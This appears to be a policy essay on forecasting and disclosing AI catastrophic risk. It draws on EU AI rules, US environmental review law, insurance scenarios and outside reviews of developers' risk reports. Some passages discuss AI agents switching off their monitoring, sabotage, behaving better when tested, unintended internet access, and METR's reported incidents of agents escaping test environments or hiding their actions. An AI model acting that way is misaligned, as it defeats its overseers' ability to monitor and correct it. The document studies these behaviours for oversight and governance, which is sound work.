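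The estimate may be a range of times or a probability distribution. The company may consider aggregate forecasts, surveys and other estimates that it produces with other providers. It must justify its estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Other parts of the Code support this duty. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached, so companies always have a tier left to forecast. Once a model is on the market, companies must use their best efforts to collect information relevant to the timelines. They must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, and record every update in a changelog. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of the company's final approval. An official could therefore compare successive versions to see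 whether a company kept pushing back its forecast dates or reached tiers earlier than it had forecast.

METR (2025) has published a model framework with a form for this estimate. For cyberattacks, the company fills in the probability that it will develop a model above its current highest tier within a given number of months. It then gives the dates at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and states its justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. A company that enters 3, 10 and 24 months estimates a 10 per cent chance of passing the tier within 3 months, a 50 per cent chance within 10 and a 90 per cent chance within 24. Over many such forecasts, the true date should fall between the first and last figures 80 per cent of the time.

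The Code lets a company write "between 6 and 24 months" without saying how sure it is, so nobody could score the answer properly if a model reached the tier after 25 months. The Code is even looser about its separate estimates of likelihood and severity, since two companies could both write "unlikely" and mean very different probabilities.

The companies also define their own tiers. If one company expects to reach its third cyber tier in one year and another expects to reach its third in two years, the first may be progressing faster or may have set a lower threshold. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss a common standard. It found that differences between developers' approaches make it hard to compare them or understand the overall risk.

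OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how much of this the public can see. It is the summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the Code, and OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says it explains how the company's practices align with the EU rules. The summary describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, for biological and other weapons, and for loss of control, but it contains no timelines. OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for these risks, but it publishes no figures in the summary. It calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and sets out no tiers for it. The version that goes to the AI Office may well contain more.

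OpenAI's tiers would also need tighter wording before anyone could settle a forecast about them. A model reaches the top cyber tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A resolver would have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened". OpenAI has also treated some models as past a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that they were. That is prudent, but a change in the company's caution could then move the date on which a tier counts as reached. Forecasters should specify whether they mean the day a model demonstrates the ability or the day OpenAI can no longer rule it out.

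Under the Code, past forecasts could affect the safety margin a company must leave when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The Code mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example of the uncertainty that the margin should reflect. If a company gave a median of 18 months for reaching a tier and reached it in five, the AI Office could reasonably ask for a wider margin next time, such as putting the next tier's safeguards in place a year earlier. The Code does not spell out any such calculation or require companies to score their old timelines, so it would be up to the AI Office to ask.

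### Pooled and anonymous forecasts

The Code lets companies draw on estimates they produce together, so they could combine their forecasts and publish the result without names. The taskforce in which signatories and the AI Office discuss how to apply the Code discussed pooled, anonymous forecasts in March 2026. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office presented ways that data on how people use a model can support monitoring and risk assessment after release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Such data could supply both the baselines and the results that forecasts need.

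Participants at the July meeting also discussed clauses that let a developer proceed with more capable models because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe. The AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. A forecast that assumes a certain level of caution may fail if a rival's release changes the company's plans. This is especially likely for a pooled forecast, since one company's decision could change the assumptions of all the others.

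Averaging several forecasts always gives a Brier score (lower is better) at least as good as the average of their individual scores, and the gain is larger the more the forecasts disagree. Suppose three developers put the chance of some harm at 10, 20 and 60 per cent, so that the pooled forecast is 30 per cent. If the harm happens, their individual scores average about 0.54 and the pooled forecast scores 0.49. If it does not, the figures are about 0.14 and 0.09. The pooled forecast may still score worse than the best individual forecast, but nobody knows in advance which one that is.

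Anonymity should make companies more candid. A developer that publicly gave a 30 per cent chance of passing a dangerous tier within six months would invite alarming headlines, questions from investors and perhaps a lawsuit if harm followed. It would also show its rivals how fast it was moving. If forecasts were pooled anonymously, it could give the same number with little risk.

Academic studies of risk use anonymity for similar reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected experts' answers anonymously and reported them only in aggregate, partly because some of the experts may work for organisations with an interest in the result. Even in a scenario with pragmatic measures to reduce harm, the experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5 per cent for all 24 risks, and above 10 per cent for five areas, including weapons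 and cyberattacks, and inequality and unemployment. A company would probably not publish estimates this high about its own products under its own name.

When only the pooled average is published, outsiders cannot track any one developer's accuracy. If the average is 10 per cent and the harm occurs, readers cannot tell a company that forecast 40 per cent from one that forecast 1 per cent. Developers also have less incentive to be accurate. In a pool of ten, a developer that reports 5 per cent instead of the 30 per cent it believes lowers the average by only 2.5 points and shares the blame with nine others. If several members do the same, the average can be far too low while still appearing to be the considered judgement of an entire industry.

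Anonymity may also offer companies little protection. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code assumed that its safety chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in the online collection *AI Act Documents*. If the pool published each estimate without a name, people who follow the industry could probably match the shortest cyber timeline to the company that had just announced the strongest hacking model. Publishing only the average would hide the companies better, but it would also hide their disagreement, which is often the most useful part. The average would be 30 per cent whether every company said 30 or half said 5 and half said 55.

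Pooling forecasts also requires a shared question. Under Measure 1.1, each company forecasts when it will pass its own tier, so an average would combine predictions of different events. The companies would have to agree on one event, such as the first time any signatory's model completes a named set of hacking tasks under an outside tester's supervision. Agreeing on an event is much easier than sharing detailed safety evidence in private, which Cotra reports companies have tried and found very difficult.

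How much more candid companies would be in an anonymous pool depends on whom they fear. The AI Office already receives each company's timelines with the company's name attached, so a pool run by the office would hide companies' identities from the press and competitors, but not from the regulator. If companies also slant what they tell the regulator, an independent body would have to collect the estimates and keep the names from everyone, including the office.

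Naming the companies later would recover some of the lost accountability. The collecting body could publish the unsigned estimates immediately, then publish each company's forecast and score once the event has happened or the deadline has passed. Competitors would learn little from a timeline that old. Companies would still hesitate over numbers that might later embarrass them, so their forecasts would probably be less candid than if they stayed anonymous permanently. The companies could measure part of this difference by submitting some forecasts under each rule and comparing the results.

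Compulsory named forecasts would be the most accountable option, but the Code is a weak way to impose them. A company may withdraw its signature at any time, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms, although it would still have to comply with the AI Act in some other way. The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years and invites signatories to sign the updated text, so any of them could refuse a stricter forecasting duty.

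## Disclosing unlikely catastrophes and missing knowledge

A developer can learn within months whether its forecast of emotional reliance was right, but if it estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of its model helping someone start an epidemic, it will probably never find out whether that estimate was right. It may also have little evidence for the number. Federal agencies faced both problems when they wrote about oil spills, reactor accidents and pesticides. The Council on Environmental Quality tried two rules for such cases before it withdrew its regulations in 2025.

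### From worst cases to credible evidence

Under the Council's 1978 regulations, an agency that lacked an important fact had to find it out, unless the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how. If the agency went ahead without the fact, its impact statement had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how likely the worst case was.

Courts enforced this rule strictly. In the early 1980s, the Army Corps of Engineers was considering a port for supertankers at Galveston, Texas, but scientists could not predict an oil spill's effects beyond the first 24 hours. A federal appeals court held that the Corps still had to describe what might happen if a tanker lost its entire cargo in the bay, however unlikely that was. Another appeals court told the Bureau of Land Management to consider that the herbicides it sprayed on forests in Oregon might cause cancer, although the agency believed they were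 safe.

In 1986, after heavy criticism, the Council replaced the worst-case rule. An agency that could not obtain an important fact now had to:

- state that the information was missing;
- explain why it mattered;
- summarise the credible scientific evidence that did exist;
- evaluate the possible effects by methods that scientists generally accept.

Agencies still had to cover unlikely catastrophes, provided that the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence and not on "pure conjecture".

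One appeals court still required agencies to analyse worst cases, because it traced the duty to rulings older than the Council's regulations. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that duty in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort in Washington State, near the winter range of more than 30,000 mule deer, and the state's game department warned that the herd might shrink by more than half. The appeals court held that if the Forest Service could not get adequate information about the effects, it had to analyse the worst possible ones. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Petitioners* argued that NEPA required no such analysis, and the justices unanimously agreed. They reasoned that the Council had good grounds for its new rule, since the old one could distort decisions by "overemphasizing highly speculative harms".

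The Council withdrew its regulations in 2025, including the 1986 rule, although an agency can keep that rule in its own procedures. *Robertson* is still good law, so NEPA does not require a worst-case analysis. Since 2023 the statute itself has referred to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but it does not specify whether these include an unlikely catastrophe. It also does not expressly require an agency to list what it does not know.

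### Endless speculation or ignorance counted as safety

Critics of the 1978 rule had a good point, because a worst case can always be made worse. A tanker could spill its cargo, and the spill could happen in a storm, during the spawning season, while the nearest clean-up ships were under repair. Each added detail makes the scenario worse but less likely. An opponent of the port can always ask for another, and a reader who remembers the catastrophe may overlook a smaller harm that is almost certain.

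The 1986 rule had the opposite weakness. It required credible evidence before an agency analysed a catastrophe, but it applied to cases where evidence was missing. If nobody has studied whether a herbicide causes cancer, an agency can truthfully report that it has no credible evidence of a danger. A company that doesn't pay for the study avoids the risk of bad news and can treat its ignorance as a sign of safety.

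The duty to state what is missing and why it matters partly solves this problem without speculation. Anthropic made such an admission in its October 2024 review of its own record. Its original framework called for tests with a safety margin, so that they would give warning even if the company scaled up its models sixfold before testing again. Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to provide that margin, and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its techniques. The company judged the risk minimal. Without the admission, readers would have assumed that models that passed the tests had the full margin.

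Donald Hunsaker and Donald Lee examined the 1978 rule while the Council was revising it, and thought that agencies had misread it. In their view, an agency had to describe the worst effects of a reasonable event, not the worst event anyone could imagine. They suggested a minimum probability below which agencies could ignore an event. A cut-off would stop the stories about storms and broken ships, but it works only if someone can estimate the probability well enough, and for new technology that estimate is often missing.

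### Four accidents compared with their forecasts

Hunsaker and Lee's audit, published in Environment Canada's conference proceedings, compared accidents at four energy projects with what each project's environmental review had predicted. Three of the reviews were full impact statements and the fourth was a shorter environmental assessment.

| Project and date of forecast | What the assessment expected | What happened |
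|---|---|---|
| Underground oil store, Louisiana (1977) | Small, local fires that would mainly produce smoke | 72,000 barrels escaped in 1978, a fire burned for six days and one worker died |
| Three Mile Island reactor, Pennsylvania (1976) | A total radiation dose of 1,100 person-rem within 50 miles after a large loss of coolant | Estimates of the dose from the 1979 accident ranged from 300 to 3,500 person-rem and averaged 1,900 |
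| Trans-Alaska oil pipeline (1972) | Spilled oil would kill the plants it covered | Some plants grew back at two of the three spill sites |
| Geothermal test well, Louisiana (1980) | Leaking drilling mud could leave soil unable to support plants | Mud leaked for about a year without serious contamination, and staff later used it to improve the soil |

The forecast for the oil store was the worst. Both of its impact statements focused on spills during transport and grossly underestimated how much oil could spill in a fire. They also dismissed the risk to workers as very small. The Alaska forecast overestimated the harm from the oil but overlooked the clean-up crews, whose trampling did at least as much damage as the oil at one site.

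The forecast for Three Mile Island was within a factor of two of the average estimate, which Hunsaker and Lee called remarkable. Some of this accuracy was luck, because the plant's owners had not foreseen the sequence of events. A valve stuck open, and operators who misunderstood the problem switched off the pumps that were replacing the lost water. The accident happened only 13 months after the reactor received its operating licence, which makes the stated low probability look doubtful, although one accident cannot disprove it.

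The audit is weak evidence about the worst-case rule because three of the four documents were written before the rule existed. The geothermal assessment did describe a worst case, a blowout at twice the planned flow, which never occurred. Because all four projects had already had an accident, the researchers could not learn how often assessments include warnings of accidents that never happen.

A catastrophe scenario can be worth writing even if it is a poor forecast, so long as it changes what people measure or keep ready. Hunsaker and Lee thought that a worst-case analysis for Three Mile Island might have led to better radiation monitoring around the plant. The estimates of the dose might then have differed by less than a factor of ten. At the geothermal well, staff knew which leaks to expect and quickly dealt with a saltwater leak.

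### How uncertainty disappears from assessments

Specialists often know how uncertain a prediction is, but that uncertainty may not be passed on to the person who decides. Tennøy, Kværner and Gjerstad (2003), in *Prediksjoner, usikkerhet og etterprøvbarhet i fagutredninger og konsekvensutredninger*, followed predictions from 14 Norwegian cases through successive documents. Four of 15 technical reports did not describe the uncertainty at all. Neither did seven of 11 impact statements, which drew on such reports, or seven of 13 documents that officials used to make decisions.

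These omissions mattered because the predictions varied widely in quality. Of 15 traffic forecasts, 12 were within 30 per cent of the measured result, but the effects on groundwater were far greater than expected. An official who saw both predictions stated without any uncertainty could not have known which to trust. All three air-pollution forecasts were ranges, and the results fell within them. The researchers recommended ranges for other subjects too. In 2006 they extended the work to 22 cases and again found that decision-makers often did not learn that a prediction was uncertain.

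Impact assessments elsewhere often mention uncertainty but may not examine it closely. Larsen (2014), in *Uncertainty in Impact Assessment*, used a keyword search to find that 85 of 100 Danish reports addressed uncertainty, but did not judge how well they did so. *Analysis of uncertainty consideration in environmental assessment* (2016) looked more closely at 12 Canadian assessments. Three disclosed no uncertainty, and none explored it through worst cases or probabilities. In one, a review panel accepted that a gold and copper mine had uncertain effects on a local grizzly bear population that was close to endangered, but found the effects insignificant because bears were doing better across the province.

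### The meaning of "very low but not negligible"

Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible". The phrase rules out zero, and presumably 30 per cent, but it could mean 1 in 50 or 1 in a million. If the sabotage contributed to a disaster that killed a million people, the first figure would imply an average of 20,000 deaths and the second an average of one. A company could also repeat the phrase in successive reports while its own estimate rose tenfold. OpenAI's explanation that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability likewise fits a 2 per cent chance as well as a 60 per cent one.

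Readers interpret such phrases very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, although they had all agreed to the wording.

Words for small probabilities can mislead by a larger factor. In 2004, Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry told heart patients how likely their medicine's side effects were, using either words or numbers. Patients who read that inflammation of the pancreas was "rare" put their chance of getting it at 18 per cent on average, when the true figure was 0.04 per cent. Those who saw the number gave an average of 2.1 per cent, which was still about fifty times too high.

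Some institutions define their probability terms, but their definitions differ. "Very unlikely" means a chance of up to 10 per cent in reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and 5 to 20 per cent in American intelligence assessments. The panel's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1 per cent. This category is too broad for catastrophes, where the difference between 1 in 200 and 1 in 200,000 could determine whether a release is acceptable.

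A developer can fairly object that 0.3 per cent looks more precise than its knowledge allows. It could instead publish a range, such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 over the next year, and explain how it chose each end. The higher figure might assume that the company's monitoring misses half of all sabotage attempts, and the lower one that it misses one in twenty. Critics could then challenge those assumptions, and the company would know to measure how many attempts its monitoring misses. A range from nearly zero to 50 per cent would at least show that calling the risk "very low" was unjustified.

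### What can be tested if the catastrophe never happens

Smaller, similar incidents often precede big accidents. In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators there also cut off the emergency water too soon. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and someone noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned in a memo that other operators might make the same mistake, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. Since then, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed such incidents as precursors and estimated how close each one came to damaging a reactor's core.

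AI developers could forecast precursors of their own. A company might forecast a 20 per cent chance that, within six months, its reviewers will confirm more than five cases of an AI agent trying to switch off its own monitoring. Outsiders could score that forecast after six months, like any other. A low count might only mean that the monitoring missed attempts, so the company would also need to test it by planting fake ones. If its monitors caught 40 of 50 planted attempts and eight real ones, there were probably about ten real attempts in total, assuming that the real ones were no better hidden than the planted ones.

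A developer can also set out the steps that would have to occur before a catastrophe and estimate how likely each one is. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) recommends detailed scenarios of this kind, partly because they show where somebody could intervene. In its example of a biological attack, suspicious questions to a model could prompt the security services to check laboratories for the materials needed for the next step.

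Suppose a developer gives these invented figures for one year:

| Step, if all earlier steps have happened | Chance |
|---|---|
| A group seriously attempts an attack with the model's help | 20% |
| It gets past the model's safeguards | 10% |
| It produces a working pathogen | 5% |
| It releases the pathogen effectively | 20% |

Multiplying these figures gives a combined estimate of 1 in 5,000. Nobody can test that estimate, but outside testers can try to get past the safeguards. If they find that a determined group would succeed 60 per cent of the time, the estimate rises to about 1 in 830. The figures must allow for links between the steps, because a group clever enough to defeat the safeguards is probably also better in the laboratory. The estimate also omits every route the company has not thought of, just as the owners of Three Mile Island omitted routes they had not thought of. It covers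 only one path, so the developer should not present it as the whole risk.

When tests find no sabotage, a developer can still state how high the true rate might be. If a model completes n independent tasks without sabotage, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 such tasks, the limit is 1 in 1,000, which would still allow up to 1,000 acts of sabotage a day if the model handles a million tasks daily. The calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble real work and that the model does not behave better when it recognises a test. The developer would have to defend these assumptions separately.

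Finally, a developer can commit in advance to how test results would change its risk estimate. Suppose it puts a risk at 1 in 1,000, sees a 10 per cent chance that its model will fail a coming test, and would raise the estimate to 1 in 200 if the model failed. To be consistent, it must lower the estimate to about 1 in 1,800 if the model passes, because the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the current estimate. A company that would not lower its estimate after a pass either does not believe the test is informative or has not accounted for the chance of failure.

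### Pricing imagined disasters

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (August 2026), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and co-authors Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit proposed that insurers estimate the cost of AI catastrophes that have never happened. They base the idea on an American terrorism insurance programme. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress agreed that the government would share insurers' losses from very large attacks. Since 2016, the Treasury has also sent insurers a yearly "data call", in which it describes an imaginary attack and asks what it would cost them. All but the smallest insurers have had to answer since 2017.

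The scenarios are specific enough for insurers to look up which affected buildings and businesses they cover and add up the claims. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, in a light south-westerly wind. In the 2026 version, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants would cost more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

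The case for doing the same with AI rests on how expected yearly loss is calculated, which is by multiplying each scenario's yearly frequency by its average cost and adding up the results. Suppose the only kind of AI accident on record happens once in ten years and costs $1 billion, for an average of $0.1 billion a year. An imagined disaster that costs $240 billion and has a 1 in 500 chance each year adds $0.48 billion. An analyst who relied only on history would miss more than four-fifths of the total. Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write the scenarios and a separate group of underwriters to estimate their frequency and cost, so that a scenario isn't judged likely because it is vivid. This answers the old complaint about limitless speculation better than either of the Council's rules, because the underwriters can rate a scenario as nearly impossible whatever the writers imagine.

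However, the terrorism data call does not test that second part, because it asks insurers how much an attack would cost if it happened, not how likely it is. Carpenter et al. expect underwriting discipline to calm exaggerated fears about AI, but a cost estimate without a probability could just as easily increase them. Insurers would have to supply the probabilities too, and they have no more experience of AI catastrophes than anyone else.

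Insurers may also have little money at stake. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers withdrawing from AI risks. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company has told prospective shareholders that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover such an incident. An insurer whose policies exclude damage by AI could truthfully answer that a scenario would cost it nothing. Even where cover exists, claims can be a small part of the harm. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in July 2024, the insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would pay for 10 to 20 per cent of it. Lost jobs or damage to public debate might produce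 no claims.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe, unlike a bomb in one city, could be global and set off others. But they argue that the damage would still resemble events insurers already study, and that nobody will know whether the method works until someone tries it. The 2025 model treats disasters as independent of one another. The paper presenting it concedes that this is unrealistic, since attackers who discover a new weakness may use it repeatedly. Scenario writers may also favour dramatic events or ones they understand well. Some scenarios may have to stay secret, because publishing an undefended weakness could help an attacker or, as the paper suggests, a misaligned AI system.

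No scenario in the data calls has come true, so nobody has checked the insurers' answers against a real attack. An AI version could partly avoid this problem by including a few modest events likely to happen within a year or two, such as a day-long failure of a widely used model.

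## Public comment and outside review

Outsiders can find a weak assumption in a forecast long before events prove the forecast wrong, if they can see the reasoning and get answers to their comments. NEPA's 1978 regulations required agencies to publish a draft impact statement and then respond to substantive comments in one or more of five ways: changing the proposal, studying another alternative, improving the analysis, correcting a fact, or explaining why the comment needed no further response. Agencies attached the comments, or a summary if there were very many, to the final statement.

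Under the Bureau of Land Management's handbook, a comment is substantive if it gives reasons to doubt the agency's facts or methods, supplies new information, or proposes a reasonable alternative. A comment that only states opposition, such as "I oppose this mine", does not qualify, no matter how many people submit it.

### Why the duty to answer matters

Suppose a draft impact statement forecasts that a mine will lower the local water table by one metre, and a hydrologist points out that the agency's measurements end before a long drought. At a public meeting, officials could move on without answering her. If they have to reply in writing, they must either redo the calculation with newer measurements or explain why the drought makes no difference. Readers learn something about the forecast either way, and a court can later compare the objection with the reply. Staff who expect this exchange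 also have a reason to check their figures before they publish the draft.

The duty to respond does not guarantee a good answer. Agencies sometimes write "comment noted" beside a point that deserves a fuller answer, and they may reject any comment if they give reasons.

AI developers have no comparable duty to respond to outside criticism. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) worked through Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026 claim by claim. Part of Anthropic's argument was that it would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. He objected that during one evaluation models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. An agency would have had to print and respond to that objection, but Anthropic does not have to.

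As an outsider, he also found it hard to evaluate several claims about training. Members of the public can test a document's logic, but testing evidence that the company keeps private requires access to it.

### The Environmental Protection Agency's grades

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review other agencies' impact statements and publish its comments. Until 2018 the EPA also gave each draft two grades, one for the project and one for the document.

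| Subject | Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Project | LO | No objections |
| Project | EC | Concerns: changes could better protect the environment |
| Project | EO | Objections: the agency should avoid significant harm |
| Project | EU | Unsatisfactory: the project should not go ahead as proposed |
| Document | 1 | Adequate information |
| Document | 2 | Insufficient information: the final statement needs more |
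| Document | 3 | Inadequate: the agency should revise the draft and invite comments again |

The EPA could give an EU-1 to an honest, thorough statement about a destructive dam and an EC-3 to an inadequate one about a fairly harmless road. If it gave an EU or a 3, the worst grades on the two scales, it could refer an unresolved dispute to the Council on Environmental Quality.

The EPA stopped grading draft impact statements in October 2018 and now sends only written comments. Comments can explain a problem better than a grade can, but grades made it easy to compare hundreds of drafts. In 2000 Kelly Tzoumis and Linda Finegold used them to compare drafts going back to the 1970s and found no clear improvement. Anyone repeating that study today would have to read and score the comments. Separate grades for the risk and the evidence would suit AI documents too, because a company can be right that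 a risk is low and still offer poor evidence for it.

### How often comments change a decision

Two studies described by Emerson and colleagues reached different conclusions about NEPA's effect. In 1993 Clare Ginger and Paul Mohai examined several hundred statements on proposed wilderness areas and found that the process had a limited effect on agencies' decisions. In 2016 John Ruple and Mark Capone studied 16 statements on oil and gas projects and found that the expected damage fell substantially between the draft and the final version. Emerson and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Congress makes the final decision on wilderness areas, whereas the agency that writes an oil and gas statement also decides on the project.

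Neither study isolates the effect of comments. For example, a gas company might drop some of its wells between the draft and the final statement because the price of gas has fallen. Ashley Stava and colleagues came closer in 2025 by tracing changes in about a hundred impact statements back to public comments. They found that comments had substantively altered roughly six in ten decisions. This is encouraging, but an agency that wants to look responsive may credit the public with a change it would have made anyway.

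Even when an agency receives many comments, their effect on its decision is hard to see. In 2000 the Forest Service received more than a million responses to its draft impact statement on banning new roads in undeveloped parts of the national forests. The final rule was stricter than the draft. It restricted logging as well as roads, and it applied immediately to the Tongass forest in Alaska, where the draft would have postponed the decision. Most commenters wanted stronger protection, but the outgoing Clinton administration may have wanted it too.

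Comment counts can also be fraudulent. The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million comments supporting the repeal, most of them in the names of people who had not agreed, and one college student had submitted 7.7 million opposing it under invented names. An agency is better protected against such fraud if it answers arguments instead of counting comments, since a million copies of one letter need only one reply. Language models weaken this protection because one person can now generate thousands of comments that each raise a different, plausible technical point.

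Genuine commenters are not a representative sample of the public. In 2006 Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analysed nearly 1,700 comments on US federal rules and found that businesses had written more than half of them, and that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted. A developer that invited comments on its forecasts would probably hear from rivals, large customers and safety researchers, but from few translators or lonely teenagers. Canada's federal assessment agency helps some groups pay for experts and travel, and a developer or regulator could do the same for a trade union or a mental-health charity.

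### Yearly risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest test of compulsory public reports on harm to society. It applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must assess every year how its design and use could harm elections, fundamental rights, children, public health and people's mental well-being, among other things. It must also pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance. Within three months of receiving the audit report, the company must publish it with the risk assessment and a description of its safeguards.

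If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. This is close to NEPA's duty to answer, but the company has to answer only its auditor, and members of the public have no right to a reply.

The European Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and they began submitting assessments that August. Most of the public had to wait until late November 2024 to read them, because companies publish the assessments after the audit. By then, the companies had completed the next year's assessments.

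Many of the platforms' first reports rated each risk before and after safeguards, using words such as "high" and "low". They described moderation teams, reporting tools and age limits at length. In March 2025 a coalition of civil society groups reviewed these reports and criticised the platforms for concentrating on what users post and neglecting the effects of design, such as recommendation systems that keep people watching. The coalition also found that the reports contained too little data to check whether the safeguards worked, and little evidence that the platforms had consulted affected people. These groups campaign for stricter regulation, but anyone can confirm the lack of data by reading the reports.

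Auditors could fairly easily check whether a platform had completed its assessment on time, covered the risks named in the law and kept the supporting documents. They had more trouble deciding whether safeguards were "reasonable, proportionate and effective", because no one had set a benchmark, and they often relied on definitions supplied by the company they were auditing. Some also declined to give a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which left readers without an independent view of some of the most disputed questions. Daniel Holznagel, a German judge who has written about the audits, criticised both practices in 2025.

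Better auditors would solve only part of the problem. If a platform rates the risk to teenagers' mental health as "medium", no measurement of teenagers could show that the rating is wrong. If the platform instead forecast how many teenagers would use it after midnight, an auditor could compare the forecast with the company's logs.

### External review of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's external reviewers judge the content of its risk reports, while a third party separately checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report only when two conditions are both met: the report covers a model that the company has concluded crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and the public version omits so much that an outside safety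 researcher could not meaningfully judge its conclusions.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can close that gap by requesting a review of any report, public or private. It had not requested one for the August report when thezvi wrote his critique, and he urged it to do so at least next time.

A full review follows these rules:

- **Choice of reviewer.** The company consults its board and needs the Trust's approval. The reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved may have neither a financial interest nor close personal relationships there.
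- **Access.** The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust. Anthropic may remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights.
- **Publication.** Anthropic asks for public commentary within 30 days. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them.

Outside reviewers assess the report's evidence, reasoning and redactions, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. Their review normally comes after the chief executive has approved the report, whereas people comment on an impact statement while it is still a draft. Anthropic says it will try to have the review done before the board and Trust consider the report, and may require this later. The policy does not require the company to respond to the reviewers.

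### What METR found in the February report

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows what a reviewer with access can find. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Its main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

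The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50 per cent". Someone who thought the chance was 1 per cent would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 49 per cent, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule out the danger.

Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers but did not question the other 11 in the same way. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected that ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger, because AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction.

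METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied substantially on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. Under the EPA's rating system, Anthropic would have earned a good grade for the risk and a poor one for the document.

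Anthropic's reply addressed the smaller problems. METR expected the company to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the survey, and withdrew two objections in an updated review. METR still objected to the answer options and the main argument. It suggested adding an option below 1 per cent or letting employees enter any percentage, either of which would be easy to do before the next survey.

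METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more favorable. It found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

### Reviews of other developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI systems that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies gave METR more access to private information and more editorial independence than it had in its earlier work. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a restricted test environment or hiding what they had done. Companies are easier to compare in a single assessment than in separate reports where each company defines its own terms.

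Some reviews take place before a model is released. METR, for example, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published a summary in June 2026. Such an evaluation can influence the release, but testing one model is a narrower task than checking a company's whole case that its risks are acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a British research centre on AI policy, welcomes Anthropic's risk reports and expresses hope that other companies will adopt them, but notes that they still depend largely on self-reporting.

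### Secrets and redactions

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers, and a description of an efficient training method would help competitors. An outside reviewer can tell the public whether these reasons justify the omissions. In its review of Anthropic's first pilot report, METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance.

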